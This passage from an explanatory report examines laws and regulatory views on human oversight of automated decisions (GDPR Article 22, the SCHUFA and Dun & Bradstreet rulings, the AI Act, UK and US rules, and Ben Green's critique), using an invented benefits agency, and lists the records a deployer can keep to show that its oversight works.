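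Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor and what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. The report also cites work showing that incident databases use different criteria, and that some ISO standards define "AI system" differently from the AI Act. An organisation could therefore conform to one of those standards and still misjudge what the law covers.

Problems with how people and AI systems interact made up a larger share of what workshop participants raised than of what the published literature covers. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the subject is underexplored. They also leave open how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. After the workshops, Anthropic compared human approval with automated review, but the comparison covered one kind of work and could not settle the question for benefits claims.

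A regulator can reasonably require a deployer to test its own oversight arrangement and explain the choices it made. Requiring a validated method would be impractical today because hardly any exist, but accepting any method at all would make the duty meaningless.

### When a score is already a decision

EU data protection law already has its own rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. If a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

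Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review, such as having an employee click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

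The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's final step counted, the lender would have been unable to explain to the customer how the score was produced, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

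The ruling makes the override rate legally important, although the rate proves little about a model's quality. If the agency's reviewers confirm 97 per cent of proposed suspensions, a claimant can argue that the score in effect determines the outcome. The agency might answer that the model is usually right and the reviewers check carefully. To support that, it would need to show which documents the reviewers opened, how long they spent, and that they reject proposed suspensions when the evidence is poor.

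The EDPS gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. The EDPS advises deployers to assume that a system operates autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to build in oversight accordingly.

### The claimant's right and the reviewer's need

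When a decision does fall under Article 22, another part of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is much like a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides'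 interests.

The judgment settles what form the explanation should take, but not how a company can be sure that a short explanation of a complicated model is true.

These rights belong to the affected person and serve a different purpose from the information a reviewer needs. Take the claimant who declared £900 when the tax record showed £1,400. After a suspension, the agency might write to her that the model flagged a £500 difference in her March income, that a reviewer confirmed the flag, and that matching figures would have avoided the suspension. She can then contest the decision by sending the payslip that shows the extra wages were for February, even if she learns nothing about how the model works.

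The reviewer needed help before the suspension. She already knew that the two figures differed, and the most useful thing to tell her was that the model often misreads wages entered late. She is entitled to that information indirectly, through Articles 13 and 14, which require the provider to disclose the system's limitations and make its output interpretable. If an agency wrote excellent letters to claimants but gave its reviewers only a score, many of the decisions explained in those letters would be wrong.

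Article 86 will also fill a gap in the GDPR. If a person carefully reviews a decision, it can fall outside Article 22, and the claimant may then lose her right to an account of the logic. Article 86 covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so she would keep her right to an explanation however careful the reviewer was.

### Rules in the UK and the US

Although the invented agency pays in pounds, a real British agency would face lighter rules. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it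 had no "meaningful human involvement", so British organisations also face the problem of showing that a reviewer did more than click a button.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers existing rules sufficient for AI in finance and plans no rules specific to AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to have human oversight, test how their systems cope with failure, and hold senior managers personally responsible for those systems. The FCA's existing rules on major incidents will also extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm or a breach of rights, so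 the British approach could capture useful warnings that Article 73 would miss.

The US has no general federal law of this kind either. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. For "high-impact" uses, it requires testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. States add their own rules, and California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow for automated decisions from January 2027, are unusually specific about human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are clearer than "meaningful", but they don't specify what share of errors the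 reviewer must catch either.

### Whether the law should require human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks these laws may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot, such as reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that such policies also give faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can answer criticism of an unfair model by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame when the decision is wrong.

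Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. Under this rule, the benefits agency would have to test its 24 reviewers before adopting the model. If they caught too few errors, the agency would need another safeguard or would have to do without the model.

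Much of the evidence since 2022 supports his first point. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions, professionals adopted a model's discriminatory bias, and testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. His second point is harder to test, because nobody can observe how many bad systems officials would have rejected if they could not have promised human review. The Robodebt and Polish employment schemes show, though, that a badly run system can operate for years even with a formal reviewer.

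There is still a good case for keeping the mandates. A reviewer who wants ten minutes for each claim can cite her employer's duty to give her the necessary support, and she would lose that argument if the duty disappeared. Stop buttons, logs and instructions also help engineers and automated monitors. Removing the duty would not create Green's alternative, and in many places it would leave the model running with neither reviewers nor public approval.

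Green's burden of proof also has a drawback. Because methods are as immature as NIST found them, a strict regulator could reject nearly every proposal, including a model that made fewer mistakes than the staff it would assist. Green could reply that an agency that can't show its safeguards work should not experiment on people who need the money for rent. That seems right for suspensions. For reminder letters, where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, a small trial would produce better evidence than a long argument beforehand. The two approaches are compatible, because a law can require oversight and also require the deployer to show that it works.

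### Financial regulators' doubts

In 2026 some financial officials began to question human approval on more practical grounds. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, considered retaining overall accountability more important. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that more sophisticated governance might be necessary, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

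The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports similar views from banks and insurers. Participants thought that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that validating a model by understanding its inner workings would stop being practical. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These companies would save money with fewer approvals, but the coding-agent results support their views.

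The doubts are narrower than they may sound. Breeden was talking about *all* of an agent's actions, and she did not propose leaving agents unsupervised. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that one of its expert groups still listed a human in the loop among the features that can make generative AI more transparent and explainable. The FSB's position may also develop, since it opened a consultation in June with *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Anything it recommends will be non-binding.

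Most firms have not reached the point that worries Breeden. Legal 500 reports that, in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. But they used them mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The respondents may not represent the whole industry.

These doubts are also compatible with Article 14, which requires effective oversight and the ability to intervene. Apart from its rule on biometric matches, it does not require a person to approve each output, so a human-on-the-loop arrangement can comply. The firm still needs a person or system to catch errors, however, because naming an accountable senior manager does not do that.

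### Evidence a deployer can keep now

A deployer can start keeping records before the standards are ready. Each kind of record would help the benefits agency answer a regulator or court, but would still leave something unproved.

| Record | What it helps to show | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's instructions for each version of the model | Staff knew the intended use and the stated limits | That the instructions were complete, or that reviewers understood them |
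| Reviewers' training, caseloads and powers | They had the competence, time and authority to intervene | That they caught errors |
| Results of planted-error tests | The catch rate and false-alarm rate for known kinds of error | That reviewers would catch a new kind, or that the rate is legally sufficient |
| The score, the reviewer's own earlier judgement, the documents opened and the final decision | The reviewer considered more than the score | That the decision was right |
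| Appeal results and random checks of other claims | How many errors get past both the model and the reviewers | That the checkers found every error |
| A timeline of each incident | Who knew what, and how soon they acted | That better monitoring would not have found it earlier |
| Copies of explanations sent to claimants, with tests of their accuracy | The stated facts really affected the result | That claimants understood them or could use them |

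The agency should probably keep some logs longer than the six-month minimum. If an appeal takes nine months, the record of which documents the reviewer opened could be deleted before anyone asks for it. But data protection law bars the agency from keeping personal data longer than it needs. It could keep the full record for claims under appeal and a smaller, anonymous set for measuring performance.

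Even a complete log may not show that a person did the thinking. McClune cites a report that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade the company's AI answers. A log of their work would have listed every grade as a human judgement.

To meet the EDPS's definition of effective oversight, the agency would also have to show that its reviewers improve outcomes. It can estimate this by comparing their decisions with what would have happened if every flag had taken effect. With 20,000 flags a month, of which 4,000 are wrong, reviewers who catch 75 per cent of the errors prevent 3,000 wrongful suspensions. If they also cancel 10 per cent of the correct flags, they let 1,600 fraudulent claims through. These figures would be much stronger evidence for a regulator than a training certificate, but only if the agency investigates a sample of the flags its reviewers cancelled as well as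 those they confirmed. Whether protecting 3,000 honest claimants justifies missing 1,600 frauds is a political judgement.

Green would want most of this evidence before the model affects anyone, and the agency can produce some of it by then, using old claims with known outcomes. It should also keep a dated record of the catch rate it chose in advance and why. A regulator could still decide the figure was too low, but a standard the agency set before seeing the results is better evidence of good faith than one it chose afterwards to fit them.
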